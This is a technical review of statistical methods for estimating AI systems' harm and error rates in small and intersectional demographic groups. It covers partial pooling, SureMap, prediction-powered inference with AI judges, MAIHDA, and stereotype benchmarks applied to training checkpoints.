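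Partial pooling reduces the total error because direct estimates exaggerate the differences between groups. In the example, the true rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, but direct estimates from 20 cases per group have a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The group with the highest direct estimate is therefore probably highest partly by chance. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) warns that researchers who split clinical trials by type of patient tend to over-interpret extreme results in the same way. It cites simulations in which partial pooling substantially reduced the mean squared error across subgroups.

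Fogliato and colleagues found smaller but consistent gains when they measured the accuracy of four language models on each topic in a dozen multiple-choice tests. They treated accuracy on the full data as the truth and drew 1,000 samples from each test. The mean squared error of empirical Bayes was on average 30% lower than that of direct estimates and 20% lower than that of regression predictions alone. For larger groups, regression predictions could be less accurate than direct estimates. When every topic had 50 questions, their error was typically 52% higher, while the error of empirical Bayes was 14% lower.

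### Groups that share an attribute

Moving the estimate for the six elderly Hispanic women in the diabetes data towards the average of all patients ignores the data on other elderly patients and other Hispanic women. Herlihy and colleagues use that data through structured regression, which models the rate of group a as θ₀ + θ·φ_a, where φ_a is a list of the group's features and θ holds a coefficient for each feature. The 32 groups in the diabetes data are described by 42 demographic features: one for each of the four racial or ethnic categories, four age bands, two genders and 32 full combinations. Seven more features describe each group's medical history and how many of its members returned to hospital.

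The regression chooses the coefficients that minimize

Σ_a (θ₀ + θ·φ_a − Z_a)² / σ_a² + λ Σ_j |θ_j|,

where Z_a is the direct estimate for group a and σ_a² is its sampling variance. Dividing by σ_a² makes the regression follow large groups more closely than small ones. The second term is the lasso penalty, which pushes coefficients towards zero. With λ at zero, the regression reproduces the direct estimates exactly, because every group has a feature of its own. With a very large λ, every group gets the same weighted average. Herlihy and colleagues pick a value in between by ten-fold cross-validation, fitting the regression to nine tenths of the data and checking it on the remaining tenth, ten times over.

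They estimate the variance of a single case by resampling within each group, average these variances with more weight on larger groups, and divide the average by a group's size to get its σ_a². This pooled variance is less noisy than one estimated from six patients, but it assumes that outcomes vary equally in every group. That assumption is poor when harms are rare and gaps are large. For example, harm rates of 2% and 15% give variances per case of 0.020 and 0.128. A wrong σ_a² makes the estimates less precise, although they still converge on the true values as the groups grow.

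Ordinary confidence intervals would be too narrow, because the lasso introduces some bias to reduce variance. Herlihy and colleagues therefore build intervals in two stages. The lasso selects features, and a second regression then penalizes only the features that the lasso did not select. They repeat both stages on resampled residuals to get the interval.

The test treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population, so every group's true rate was known. Each of 20 samples of 5,000 admissions was used to estimate six measures of the referral model, which selected 20% of patients for extra care. One measure was the share of readmitted patients the model missed. Structured regression, James–Stein and empirical Bayes all had much smaller average errors than the direct estimates, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. All three were also more accurate than model-based metrics, an earlier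 Bayesian method that models a system's scores and derives the rates from them. Structured regression tended to be the most accurate for small groups, and empirical Bayes was slightly better for large ones.

The intervals from structured regression contained the true rate about as often as they should have, and were up to 20% narrower than the direct intervals. Those from model-based metrics were even narrower but too often failed to contain the true rate. Even so, the intervals for missed patients stayed so wide that Herlihy and colleagues concluded the sample was too small to tell whether the groups differed. Narrowing an interval by 20% is equivalent to collecting about 56% more data, which for a group of six patients means only about three more patients.

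In their second dataset, 4,282 speech clips from 105 speakers, word error rates in five commercial speech recognition systems were highest for Black men and lowest for white women. The regression moved the estimates for both groups towards the mean, and moved them further when each speaker counted as one case. That analysis is safer because clips from the same person resemble one another. Nobody knows the true error rates for these groups, so the test can't show whether the adjustment made the estimates more accurate.

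Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, build the same shared attributes into a Bayesian model. With two attributes, sex and age, they describe a group's true rate as

h_g = θ_g + τ₀ζ₀ + τ_sex ζ_sex + τ_age ζ_age + τ_both ζ_g.

Each ζ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. All groups share ζ₀, groups of the same sex share ζ_sex, groups in the same age band share ζ_age, and each group has its own ζ_g. The τ values set how large each effect tends to be. If τ_age is large and the others are small, data on men over 80 strongly affect the estimate for women over 80, but data on younger women hardly affect it. Three attributes require eight τ values, however many groups they define. The starting value θ_g is zero when the developer has only one dataset.

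SureMap sets the τ values with Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula for the expected error of an estimator that doesn't require knowing the truth. For a simple weighted estimate with a fixed prediction, it is proportional to

Σ_g [(pooled_g − ĥ_g)² / d_g + 2γ_g − 1].

The squared term grows as pooling moves an estimate away from the group's own data, and the 2γ_g term grows as the estimate relies more on that noisy data. A direct estimate gives the group's own data a weight of 1 and does not move, so it scores 0 + 2 − 1 = 1. An estimate that moves by one standard error and gives that data a weight of 0.2 scores 1 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.4. If scores averaged 0.4 over many groups, the expected error would be 60% below that of direct estimates. Since the formula needs no held-out cases, SureMap can use every label for the estimates.

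Khodak and colleagues compared SureMap with structured regression, a James–Stein method, direct estimates and a single average for everyone. SureMap was clearly the most accurate on patient records and on a test in which the language model Llama 3 70B predicted people's incomes, with the largest gains in small groups. On speech recognition it was roughly level with the James–Stein method, and the single average did best when data were extremely scarce. The scores left out groups with fewer than 40 records in the full data because their true rates were too uncertain, so the tests do not cover the rarest groups, for which a developer would most want the method.

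SureMap can also learn θ_g from other organizations that use the same AI model, and they need to share only group averages and counts. In one test, the 50 "clients" were Puerto Rico and every US state except California, and each assessed an income classifier trained on Californian data. With a tenth of the data available, using the other clients' figures halved the typical client's error compared with direct estimates, and only two of the 50 did worse. In a speech recognition test with 20 clients, errors fell by a factor of 2 to 3.5. With just one additional client, SureMap beat every method that used a single client's data.

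### Adding an AI judge's scores

Human labels limit most harm evaluations, but an AI judge can score every answer cheaply. Kawano and colleagues had a small OpenAI model score all 68,371 responses in the PRISM dataset for about six dollars. Prediction-powered inference combines such scores with human labels from a random sample. It takes the judge's average score over all of a group's answers and adds the average amount by which the labels exceed the scores in the sample:

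(1/N_g) Σ_all f_i + (1/n_g) Σ_labelled (y_i − f_i),

where f_i is the judge's score and y_i the human label. Survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator.

Suppose the judge flags 5% of all answers about a group. In a random sample of 200, it flags 4.5% and people find 6.5% harmful. The judge's rate is 2 points too low, so the estimate is 5% plus 2 points, or 7%. The correction removes any systematic error the judge makes about that group, but a weak judge adds noise. If the judge's scores and people's labels are equally variable, the judge improves the estimate only when their correlation is above 0.5.

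The tuned form guards against a weak judge. It starts from the direct estimate and adds λ times the difference between the judge's average score over all answers and its average score over the labelled ones. In the example that is 6.5% + λ × 0.5%, which gives 7% again when λ is 1 and the direct estimate when λ is 0. Kawano and colleagues estimate λ by regressing labels on scores across all groups, so λ is near zero when the judge's scores don't predict the labels. Survey statisticians call this the generalized regression estimator.

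Neither form uses another group's labels, except through λ. Prediction-powered smoothing does use them, by applying the Fay–Herriot model to the tuned estimates. The judge's scores can then make each group's own estimate more precise, and their average for the group can also serve as a predictor of its rate. Taxonomy smoothing, an extension of this method, adds effects for broader categories, so groups in the same category influence each other more.

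Kawano and colleagues first tested these methods on the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model across 34 types of task. The benchmark had 9,324 questions with known answers. Each of 100 samples used 932 labels, about 27 per task type. In place of a judge they used three kinds of auxiliary information: the answers of an older model specialized in mathematics, the answers of a small general model, and the share of older models that had answered each question correctly. The first two were weak predictors of phi-4's results, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33, and the third was a strong one at 0.61. The root mean squared errors, in percentage points of accuracy, were:

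| Estimator | Mathematics model | General model | Past difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, labels only | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Plain prediction-powered | 10.6 | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| Tuned prediction-powered | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Fay–Herriot, labels only as input | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Prediction-powered smoothing | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Taxonomy smoothing | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

With weak auxiliary information, plain prediction-powered inference did worse than ignoring it altogether. Tuning cut λ to about a third and removed the damage.

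Simple pooling, which moves the direct estimates towards a common average, lowered the error only from 8.19 to 8.04 points. One likely reason is that accuracy differs widely between task types, so the average predicts any one of them poorly. Simple pooling did much better in the diabetes results, so its value depends on how similar the groups are. With past difficulty as the auxiliary, the error fell to 7.22 points using the tuned estimates as input, 6.06 using each task type's average difficulty as a predictor, and 5.94 using the taxonomy.

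The second study estimated average satisfaction in the 63 PRISM groups, each combining a language model with a type of conversation. A sample of 6,837 ratings gave about 108 per group. On the 100-point scale, the error was 2.51 points for direct estimates and 2.25 for smoothing with the judge's scores. It fell to 1.53 when the smoothing also used the length of each response, whether it answered an opening prompt, and whether the participant had chosen it over the alternatives. In the quarter of groups with the least precise direct estimates, this version cut the average width of the 95% intervals from 15 points to 7.

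Neither study compared demographic groups or measured a rare harm. A harm evaluation might also lack data as informative as a participant's choice between responses, so its gains could be closer to those from the judge alone.

### Choosing an estimator without knowing the truth

A developer who doesn't know the true rates cannot calculate the errors in these tables, and the best estimator changes with the data. In the PRISM study, taxonomy smoothing beat simpler smoothing when both used only the judge, but did worse when both also used the extra information about each response. Kawano and colleagues propose choosing the estimator with a cross-validation score calculated from the labelled sample.

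The procedure splits each group's labels at random into five parts. It fits a candidate estimator to four parts, compares the candidate's estimate for each group with the direct estimate from the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been held out once. The average squared difference, a naive score, is usually far too high because a direct estimate from a fifth of a small sample is very noisy. The first correction estimates that noise from the differences between the five parts and removes it from the score.

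A second bias remains because all five parts come from the same sample. If the sample happens to contain too many harmful answers, the parts used for checking contain too many as well, and a candidate that follows the sample closely looks better than it is. The size of this bias is

d_g − 2 Cov(direct estimate, candidate estimate).

For the direct estimate, the covariance equals d_g, so the score is too low by d_g. For a candidate that ignores the labels, the covariance is zero, so the score is too high by d_g. Kawano and colleagues estimate the covariance from the sample and subtract the bias. The covariance has the same role as the 2γ_g term in Stein's formula.

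In the first PRISM sample, the corrected score ranked all seven candidates in the same order as their true errors. Over 100 samples, the estimators chosen with it had an average error of 1.54 points, compared with 1.53 for the naive score and 1.56 for a method that set aside half the labels for validation. The corrections did not improve the choice of estimator, but they made the reported error more accurate. It was 1.07 times the chosen estimator's true error, compared with 4 times for the naive score and 2.6 times for the separate validation sample. A developer needs the reported error to decide whether to buy more labels. Because the score averages over groups, the estimator with the best score can still be badly wrong about one group.

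### When pooling hides a harmed group

The main objection to partial pooling is that a small group that suffers more harm will look close to average. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, ran into this problem on Hospital Compare, a website that published death rates after heart attacks. Its statistical model moved small hospitals' rates towards the national average. In *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization*, George, Ročková and colleagues (2015) ask whether the data showed that each small hospital was close to average or the model assumed it. Such a finding would be surprising, because earlier research had fairly consistently found higher death rates at hospitals that treat few patients. According to Chicago Booth's *How Health-Insurance Subsidies Can Help Patients and Hospitals*, the team analysed records of 377,615 patients at 4,289 hospitals, and the model's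 predictions fitted worst at the smallest hospitals.

The same thing can happen with harm rates. Suppose the group with 20 cases in the earlier example has a true rate of 15%. Its pooled estimate will average 5.9% and have a larger expected squared error than the direct estimate. For groups of this size, pooling reduces the expected squared error when the true rate is between about 1% and 13%. Nearly every group falls in that range if the statistical model's assumptions hold, but the severely harmed groups that the developer wants to find can fall above it.

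The drawback of pooling is clearest when the estimates trigger action. Suppose the developer investigates every group whose estimate exceeds 8%. A group of 20 with a true rate of 15% would be investigated about 82% of the time with direct estimates, but only about 7% of the time with pooled estimates. Direct estimates would also lead the developer to investigate 19% of groups whose true rate is the average 4%, while pooled estimates would lead it to investigate almost none of them. A developer who considers a missed harm much worse than a wasted investigation should not use pooled estimates to decide which groups to investigate.

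Pooled estimates also understate inequality across groups as a whole. In the example with 20 cases per group, the standard deviation is 2 points for the true rates, 4.8 for the direct estimates and 0.8 for the pooled estimates. Khodak and colleagues warn that SureMap is biased towards less disparity and could make a system look fairer than it is, so they advise users to examine confidence intervals along with the estimates. The estimate of σ describes overall inequality better than the spread of either the direct or the pooled estimates.

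Fogliato and colleagues note that their empirical Bayes intervals guarantee only average coverage across groups. In a set of 30 groups, coverage could average 95% with 29 groups at 96.6% and one at 50%, and that one could be the group with the most harm. They also say that someone who cares about only some of the groups should not minimize the average error over all of them.

The easiest remedy is to publish the direct and pooled estimates together. A reader who sees 15% next to 5.9% can tell that the group's own data show a higher rate of harm and that pooling lowered the estimate. The two figures don't show which is closer to the truth, though, and the Wilson interval for 3 harms out of 20 is 5% to 36%, which contains both.

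Better predictors can change the value towards which the model pulls a group's estimate. *The Hospital Compare mortality model and the volume-outcome relationship* found that adding a hospital's number of patients to the model significantly improved its predictions, because estimates for small hospitals then moved towards the typical rate for small hospitals. For a language model's harms, possible predictors include an AI judge's average harm score for the group and the amount of training text about it. A predictor helps only if it captures the reason for the harm. If the judge misses harmful answers in one group's dialect, its low average score will pull that group's estimate down further.

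A developer can also collect more cases wherever the two estimates disagree. If the observed rate is still 15% at 400 cases, the pooled estimate rises to 12.9% and no longer hides the group. But a small sample may not show any disagreement. With a true rate of 15%, a sample of 20 contains one harm or none 18% of the time, and both estimates then look ordinary. Setting a minimum number of cases for every group before testing begins is therefore safer than relying on the first small sample to reveal a high rate.

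*Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) uses other groups' labels only to learn how an AI judge's scores relate to human verdicts. The method recalibrates the scores, then corrects the result with labels from the group being estimated. It does not pull the groups' rates together, and the correction removes systematic error even if the judge behaves differently for that group. The paper applies the method to 72 comparisons of how language models answered election questions when the prompt stated different racial or party identities, or none. With at most 40 human-labelled cases per comparison, the method produced narrower intervals than standard prediction-powered inference.

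Emmenegger and colleagues prove that recalibration can beat the tuned form only when the relation between scores and verdicts is nonlinear, because tuning already accounts for a linear one. In a simulation that used one model's scores as the truth, the tuned intervals were too narrow at very small sample sizes, and fixing λ at 1 improved them. If a group has only 20 labels, the width of its interval still reflects that small number and the quality of the judge. That wider interval seems preferable to a narrow one that assumes the group resembles the others when the goal is to decide whether that particular group is being harmed.

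### Pooling neighbouring checkpoints

A developer who saves many checkpoints can also use the same group's results from neighbouring checkpoints. In the Fay–Herriot formula, the prediction m_g could be the group's estimate at the previous checkpoint, and σ² could describe how much rates normally change between checkpoints. SureMap could treat checkpoints as clients. The estimate for a group with persistently high harm would then move towards that group's own history instead of towards other groups, which would address part of the objection above.

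Like simply combining checkpoints, this kind of pooling could hide sudden changes. Suppose a group's rate is well established at 2%, and rates typically change by about 0.5 points between checkpoints. At the next checkpoint, 12 of 200 answers are harmful, or 6%. The sampling variance at the old rate is 0.02 × 0.98/200 = 0.000098, and the variance of a typical change, σ², is 0.000025, so the new data get a weight of 0.20. The pooled estimate is 2.8%, although the measured rate has tripled. Such jumps are most plausible when the training stage changes, so the developer should at least use a much larger σ² there or stop pooling across the boundary.

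The Fay–Herriot model also assumes that the errors of different estimates are independent, but they are correlated when checkpoints answer the same prompts. A suitable model would have to include this correlation, which the developer can estimate from the prompt-by-prompt results.

There is little direct evidence on how well any of this would work. Emmenegger and colleagues had election answers collected over four months but analysed only a single day. They suggest that the same borrowing could work across time but leave this for future research. Fogliato and colleagues found that analysing several language models together was only slightly more efficient than analysing each separately, but those models were unrelated, and neighbouring checkpoints have far more in common. The studies by Herlihy, Khodak and Kawano and their co-workers also used finished systems. A developer could test this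 with one thoroughly labelled set of checkpoints by drawing small samples from it, pooling them over time and counting how often the pooled estimates miss a rise that the full data confirm.

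## Intersectional groups in epidemiological models

Structured regression and SureMap estimate the harm rate for women over 80 partly from data on other women and other people over 80. If women over 80 suffer much more harm than their sex and age predict, these methods can underestimate their harm rate. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" in 1989 to describe this kind of problem, arguing that nobody could understand the discrimination Black women face by looking at race or sex alone.

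The answer can help a developer decide what training data to collect, as Herlihy and colleagues point out. If a model does badly for Black women only because it does badly for Black people and for women, more data on either group may help. If it makes further errors specific to Black women, the developer probably needs data on Black women.

### Adding and multiplying risks

Here are two invented sets of harm rates that differ only for women over 80:

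| Group | Additive | More than additive |
|---|---|---|
| Men under 80 | 2% | 2% |
| Women under 80 | 4% | 4% |
| Men over 80 | 6% | 6% |
| Women over 80 | 8% | 12% |

The rate of harmful answers is 2% for men under 80. It is 2 points higher for women under 80 and 4 points higher for men over 80. Adding both differences to the 2% predicts a rate of 8% for women over 80, so a rate of 12% means 40 more harmful answers per 1,000 than predicted.

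Multiplication gives the opposite result. Women's rate is twice men's and the rate over 80 is three times the rate under 80, which predicts 2% × 2 × 3 = 12%. On this scale the right-hand column has no interaction, and the left-hand column has less harm than expected. Whenever two attributes both affect a rate, they must interact on at least one of the two scales.

Multiplying risks sometimes describes the cause of harm better than adding them. If only medical answers do harm, prompts about people over 80 are three times as likely to be medical, and the model errs twice as often on women's symptoms as on men's, then the harm rate for women over 80 will be six times the rate for younger men. Adding is better for counting how much extra harm a group suffers. A report that gives the rates for all four combinations of age and sex lets readers check both.

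### The two steps of MAIHDA

Epidemiologists study such patterns in hundreds of groups at once with multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA). Clare Evans proposed this use of multilevel models in 2015, and *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* (Evans, Leckie and colleagues, 2024) explains the procedure. The method treats people as members of intersectional groups, called strata, much as education researchers treat pupils as members of schools.

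The analyst first fits a null model, which contains no attributes. For a numerical outcome such as blood sugar, the value for person i in group g is

y_ig = β₀ + u_g + e_ig,

where β₀ is the overall average, u_g is the group's departure from it and e_ig is the person's departure from the group's average. The model assumes that both departures follow normal distributions, with variance σ_u² between groups and σ_e² within them. The share of variance between groups, or variance partition coefficient (VPC), is

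VPC = σ_u² / (σ_u² + σ_e²).

At 100%, a person's group would determine the outcome exactly. At 0%, it would give no information.

For a yes-or-no harm, the model uses the logarithm of the odds, which are the harmful share divided by the harmless share:

log[h_g / (1 − h_g)] = β₀ + u_g.

This version has no individual error term, so analysts usually set σ_e² to 3.29, or π²/3, the variance of the standard logistic distribution.

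The second step adds the attributes as main effects, with no interaction terms:

log[h_g / (1 − h_g)] = β₀ + Σ_k β_k x_kg + u_g,

where x_kg is 1 if group g has attribute value k and 0 if it does not. Now u_g measures only how far the group departs from what its attributes predict. The proportional change in variance (PCV) is

PCV = (σ_u² in null model − σ_u² with main effects) / σ_u² in null model.

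Suppose the null model gives a between-group variance of 0.30. The VPC is 0.30/(0.30 + 3.29), or 8.4%. If adding the main effects reduces the variance to 0.03, the PCV is 0.27/0.30, so 90% of the variance between groups is additive and interactions account for the other 10%. If a typical group's harm rate is 4%, a variance of 0.30 means that 95% of groups have rates between about 1.4% and 10.9%. With a variance of 0.03, a group with a rate of 4% predicted from its attributes will usually have a true rate between 2.9% and 5.5%.

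"Additive" here refers to log-odds, and adding log-odds means multiplying odds. In the table, multiplying the odds predicts a rate of 11.5% for women over 80, so a rate of 12% would show almost no interaction and 8% would show a negative one. Evans and colleagues convert the results to percentages, which are easier to read, but the prediction still comes from multiplying odds. A developer who wants to know how many extra people a model harms should also compare the group's estimated rate with the rate predicted by adding the differences in rates.

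Studies of people have mostly found that main effects account for most of the differences between groups. Prior, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Sociodemographic inequalities in student achievement*, found this in two age cohorts of London pupils divided into 144 groups. But large interactions can remain even when the PCV is high. Hutchinson, Darko and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional inequality in general and central obesity*, analysed 452,339 participants in the UK Biobank health study, divided into 320 groups by income, neighbourhood, sex, ethnicity and age. Main effects explained 96.5% of the between-group variance in fat mass and 73.5% of that in body mass index. Yet 58 groups had a significant interaction for fat mass, and the remaining variance was larger for fat mass (15.5) than for body mass index (4.9), both on a logarithmic scale. The percentage for fat mass was high largely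 because men and women differ so much on that measure. Developers should therefore report the remaining variance as well as the PCV.

### Small shares and large harms

The VPC can be low even when one group suffers severe harm, because it averages over all groups. If 99 of 100 equal-sized groups have a harm rate of 4% and one has a rate of 30%, the between-group variance in log-odds is about 0.05 and the VPC is 1.6%. Evans and colleagues warn that the PCV would likewise hardly change if one group out of 384 had a strong interaction. They recommend inspecting the groups individually, but partial pooling can hide the harm in the individual estimates too. If 15 of the harmed group's 50 cases are harmful, pooling with a between-group variance of 0.05 lowers its estimate from 30% to about 7%.

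Large differences between individuals also keep the VPC low. The tutorial cites a study of birth weight in which only 2.9% of the variance among single births lay between groups, although the averages of the highest and lowest groups differed by 388 grams. When harms are rare, the VPC also depends heavily on how it is calculated. If two groups of equal size have harm rates of 2% and 6%, the difference between them accounts for 1% of the variance in the yes-or-no results themselves, but the formula with 3.29 gives 9%.

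Epidemiologists disagree about what to do when the share is low. Juan Merlo, who coined the name MAIHDA, has argued against aiming interventions at particular groups in that case, because this might stigmatize them and would miss many people in poor health in other groups. Bell, Holman and Jones (2019), in *Using shrinkage in multilevel models to understand intersectionality*, reply that a group's size and repeated evidence of worse health should also count. In the example with 100 groups, the group with a 30% rate accounts for only 7% of all harmful answers. Fixing the model for that group alone would leave most of the harm in place, which is a reason to reduce the overall rate as well as that group's rate.

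### Tests against known answers

The usual alternative to MAIHDA is a fixed-effects regression with a separate coefficient for every interaction. In the tutorial's example of 384 groups, that regression needs 384 coefficients, while MAIHDA needs 13 coefficients and a variance. Evans and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2018 on simulated data with 4 to 384 groups. According to *Comparing the efficacy of fixed effect and MAIHDA models in predicting outcomes* (Van Dusen, Cian and colleagues, 2024), a score that penalizes extra coefficients rose steeply for fixed effects as groups were added but barely changed for MAIHDA. This favours MAIHDA for simplicity but does not show that its estimates are more accurate.

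Bell and colleagues simulated 100 datasets for each of several scenarios to study false positives, meaning groups that appear to differ only by chance. MAIHDA produced fewer than fixed effects did, but more than its supporters had hoped. Leaving real main effects out of the model inflates σ_u², so the model shrinks chance deviations too little. For example, a group of 200 cases with a harm rate near 4% keeps about 70% of a chance deviation when σ_u² is 0.30, but about 19% when it is 0.03. Adding main effects solves most of the problem, but a real interaction between two attributes still inflates the variance and makes false positives more likely in all the other groups.

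Van Dusen and colleagues tested MAIHDA's accuracy by simulating physics scores for students in 20 groups defined by race, gender and whether their parents had degrees. MAIHDA had the smaller average error in 56 of 60 comparisons. Its error was 31% smaller in samples of 500 students and 13% smaller in samples of 5,000. For Black women whose parents had no degree, who averaged fewer than four students per sample of 500, MAIHDA reduced the error from 9.3 points to 4.9 on a 100-point test. In groups of fewer than ten, though, its estimates were consistently too low, mainly because the true score for these Black women was higher than their attributes predicted.

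*Quantitative methods for descriptive intersectional analysis with binary health outcomes* (Mahendran, Lizotte and Bauer, 2022) reports the simulations closest to a harm evaluation, with 192 groups and yes-or-no outcomes that affected 3% or 15% of people. With 2,000 or 5,000 people, or about 10 or 26 per group, MAIHDA was the most accurate of the seven methods that allow for interactions, but no better than a regression with main effects alone. With 50,000 people or more, or at least about 260 per group, MAIHDA and most of the other methods beat that regression. MAIHDA is therefore unlikely to reveal much about interactions in rare harms when a developer has only a couple of dozen cases per group. *The statistical advantages of multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* (2025) found that its advantage over simple group averages is largest when differences are subtle or data on some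 groups are sparse.

### What the terms mean

Lizotte and colleagues argued in 2020 that Evans had mistaken the main effects for overall averages and the leftover terms, u_g, for intersectional effects. Evans and two co-workers replied with a simulation showing that the main effects are averages that give more weight to groups measured more precisely.

For the harm rates in the right-hand column of the table, a conventional regression uses men under 80 as the reference group and attributes the whole 4-point excess to women over 80. If main effects are instead averages over four equally weighted groups, being a woman adds 4 points and being over 80 adds 6. The predicted rates are then 1%, 5%, 7% and 11%, and each group's actual rate differs from its prediction by 1 point. Both descriptions give the same four rates, but someone who looked only for a large u_g could miss the excess harm to women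 over 80.

Lizotte later co-wrote the simulation study with Mahendran that recommends MAIHDA for small samples. In 2024 Wilkes and Karimi also objected that a person's attributes overlap with the group those attributes define, and recommended ordinary regression. Evans, Borrell and colleagues (2024) reply in *Clarifications on the intersectional MAIHDA approach* that the critics misread the model, in which attributes belong to groups, not individuals. The reply seems right, but u_g remains just as hard to interpret, so it is safer to publish the estimated rates beside it.

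### Goodness-of-fit tests on AI errors

Herlihy and colleagues used F-tests to look for interactions in AI errors. Each test compares two regressions of the groups' rates, one with extra features, and checks whether those features improve the fit by more than chance would. The regressions leave out the separate features for each full combination of attributes, because including them would make every fit perfect.

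For the hospital referral model for patients with diabetes, adding race, age and sex to the regression significantly improved its fit for selection rates, false positive rates and accuracy, even when the regression already included patients' medical histories. False negative rates, the share of readmitted patients whom the model failed to refer, did not vary detectably between groups (p = 0.47). Herlihy and colleagues again interpreted this as a sign of too little data, not of equal rates. These tests do not show whether the harms were additive, because the only interactions they included were between readmission and each attribute, not among race, age and sex.

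Herlihy and colleagues used the speech recognition data to test whether harms by race and gender are additive. Race and gender each improved the model's fit (p below 0.003) when each speaker counted as one case. Their interaction did not, but it was significant (p below 0.001) when each clip counted as a case. The researchers rely on the safer analysis by speaker and conclude that there is evidence for additive harms and none yet for an interaction, though one could still exist.

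They also ran the tests on invented outcomes with a known structure. The tests detected a real interaction between age and race (p = 0.002) and did not report one where the effects were additive (p = 0.089). But the tests also reported a strong interaction in data where the true rates depended only on the number of diagnoses. One possible reason is that the regression used each group's average number of diagnoses in the sample, while the true rates depended on the average in the full data.

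An F-test gives a single p-value for all the added interactions together. MAIHDA also estimates their size and a value for each group. The two methods can disagree because these F-tests treat group effects as adding percentage points, while MAIHDA for a yes-or-no harm treats them as multiplying odds. Given enough data, an F-test would detect an interaction in the right-hand column of the table where MAIHDA would estimate almost none.

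### Using MAIHDA on a language model

Researchers do not appear to have applied MAIHDA to an AI system's errors, although some have used a related multilevel model to study the people who judge AI output. The basic data would be the number of cases and the number of harms in each group. Evans and colleagues show that such counts give the same estimates as individual records and are much faster to analyse. Van Dusen and colleagues cite a recommendation to have at least 20 groups.

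Detecting an interaction takes many more cases than detecting a gap between two groups. To detect the 4-point excess in the table with 80% power, a developer would need about 1,080 cases in each of the four groups. Detecting the 6-point gap between men and women over 80 would take about 350 cases in each of those two groups.

If the prompts come from templates, the statistical model also needs a term for each template, like the one Van Dusen and colleagues used for each physics course. Developers have an advantage over epidemiologists because they can write a version of each template for every group. Each group then has the same number of prompts, identical except for the group, so differences in lifestyle or medical history cannot explain an interaction.

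To track harm during training, the developer would add an effect for each checkpoint and let it vary by attribute and by group. The variation by attribute would show whether harm was changing for women or for older people in general, and the remaining variation by group would show any further change specific to older women. If every checkpoint was tested on the same prompts, the statistical model would also need a term for each prompt, so the developer could not fit it from counts alone.

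## Experiments on successive training checkpoints

Researchers have tested successive checkpoints on the same set of items, which differ from one another only in the group they mention. Because the set stays fixed, any change in the results comes from the model. Most of the evidence comes from two model families with published checkpoints: Pythia, from the nonprofit lab EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI.

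### Sentence pairs and the stereotype score

The two usual tests are CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. For *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) paid crowdworkers in the United States to write pairs of sentences. The first sentence expresses or violates a stereotype about a disadvantaged group, and the second replaces that group with an advantaged one. For example, "Old people can't learn new tricks" becomes "Young people can't learn new tricks". Five other workers checked each pair, and 1,508 of the 2,000 pairs passed. The checkpoint study described below used a revised version with 1,677 pairs.

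StereoSet mostly keeps the group the same and changes the description. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) gives the example "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", which the tester completes with "soft", "determined" or "fish". Including "fish" shows whether the model prefers sentences that make sense.

The model does not have to answer anything. It assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and adding up the logarithms gives the log-likelihood of the whole sentence. The tester divides this by the sentence's length in bytes, so that long sentences aren't at a disadvantage. For N pairs of a stereotyped sentence s and an alternative a,

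stereotype score = share of the N pairs with log P(s)/bytes(s) > log P(a)/bytes(a).

A score of 50% is supposed to mean no preference, but untrained models often don't score 50%. OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model, scored 20.7% on the religion pairs before any training. The likely reason is word length. An untrained model gives every token about the same probability, so the sentence with fewer tokens per byte counts as the preferred one. If "Jews" and "Christians" are one token each, the sentence about Christians has six more bytes for the same number of tokens. The religion score had risen to 43.2% by the end of pre-training, and part of that rise may be the length effect fading.

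A score of 43.2% also looks like a preference against stereotypes, which is doubtful. Nangia and colleagues used a different formula, which takes the group words as given and compares only the probabilities of the other words, because a name like John may get a high probability just by being common. With that formula, three older masked language models, which fill in blanks using the words on both sides, scored between 71% and 75% on religion. Nangia and colleagues knew of no practical way to calculate their score reliably for models that read from left to right, such as OLMo and Pythia. Changes in the score during training are therefore easier to interpret than its distance from 50%, at least once the earliest steps are over.

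### Doubts about the items

*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined four tests of this kind, including CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and found that they often lack a clear statement of what they measure. Later researchers who reused StereoSet had to repair or discard many items. *BanStereoSet* (2024), a Bangla version, reports 58 sentences in the original that compared unrelated groups or attributes and 47 with harmless or irrelevant stereotypes. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025), two annotators judged 78 of 134 StereoSet sentences not stereotyping at all and only 8 very stereotyping. CrowS-Pairs did better in a comparison by its own creators, in which new raters accepted 80% of its pairs and 62% of StereoSet's.

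Bad sentence pairs mostly make changes look smaller. Suppose 40% of the pairs are meaningless and the model scores 50% on them throughout training. If its score on the valid pairs rises from 60% to 70%, the overall score rises only from 56% to 62%. Bad pairs can also create a false trend if the model's choices on them depend on something else that changes during training, such as its sensitivity to awkward phrasing. Even with perfect pairs, the stereotype score measures which of two given sentences the model rates as more likely, not how often it writes something harmful.

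### Why early checkpoints can't answer questions

Bias tests that ask the model questions can fail on early checkpoints. One such test, BBQ, has 58,492 multiple-choice questions. Each describes two people and asks, for example, which of them failed classes in high school. When the text doesn't say, the right answer is that nobody can tell. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried BBQ on OLMo 2 checkpoints and found that early ones often gave no valid answer, even with five worked examples in the prompt. Others favoured a particular letter whatever the question was.

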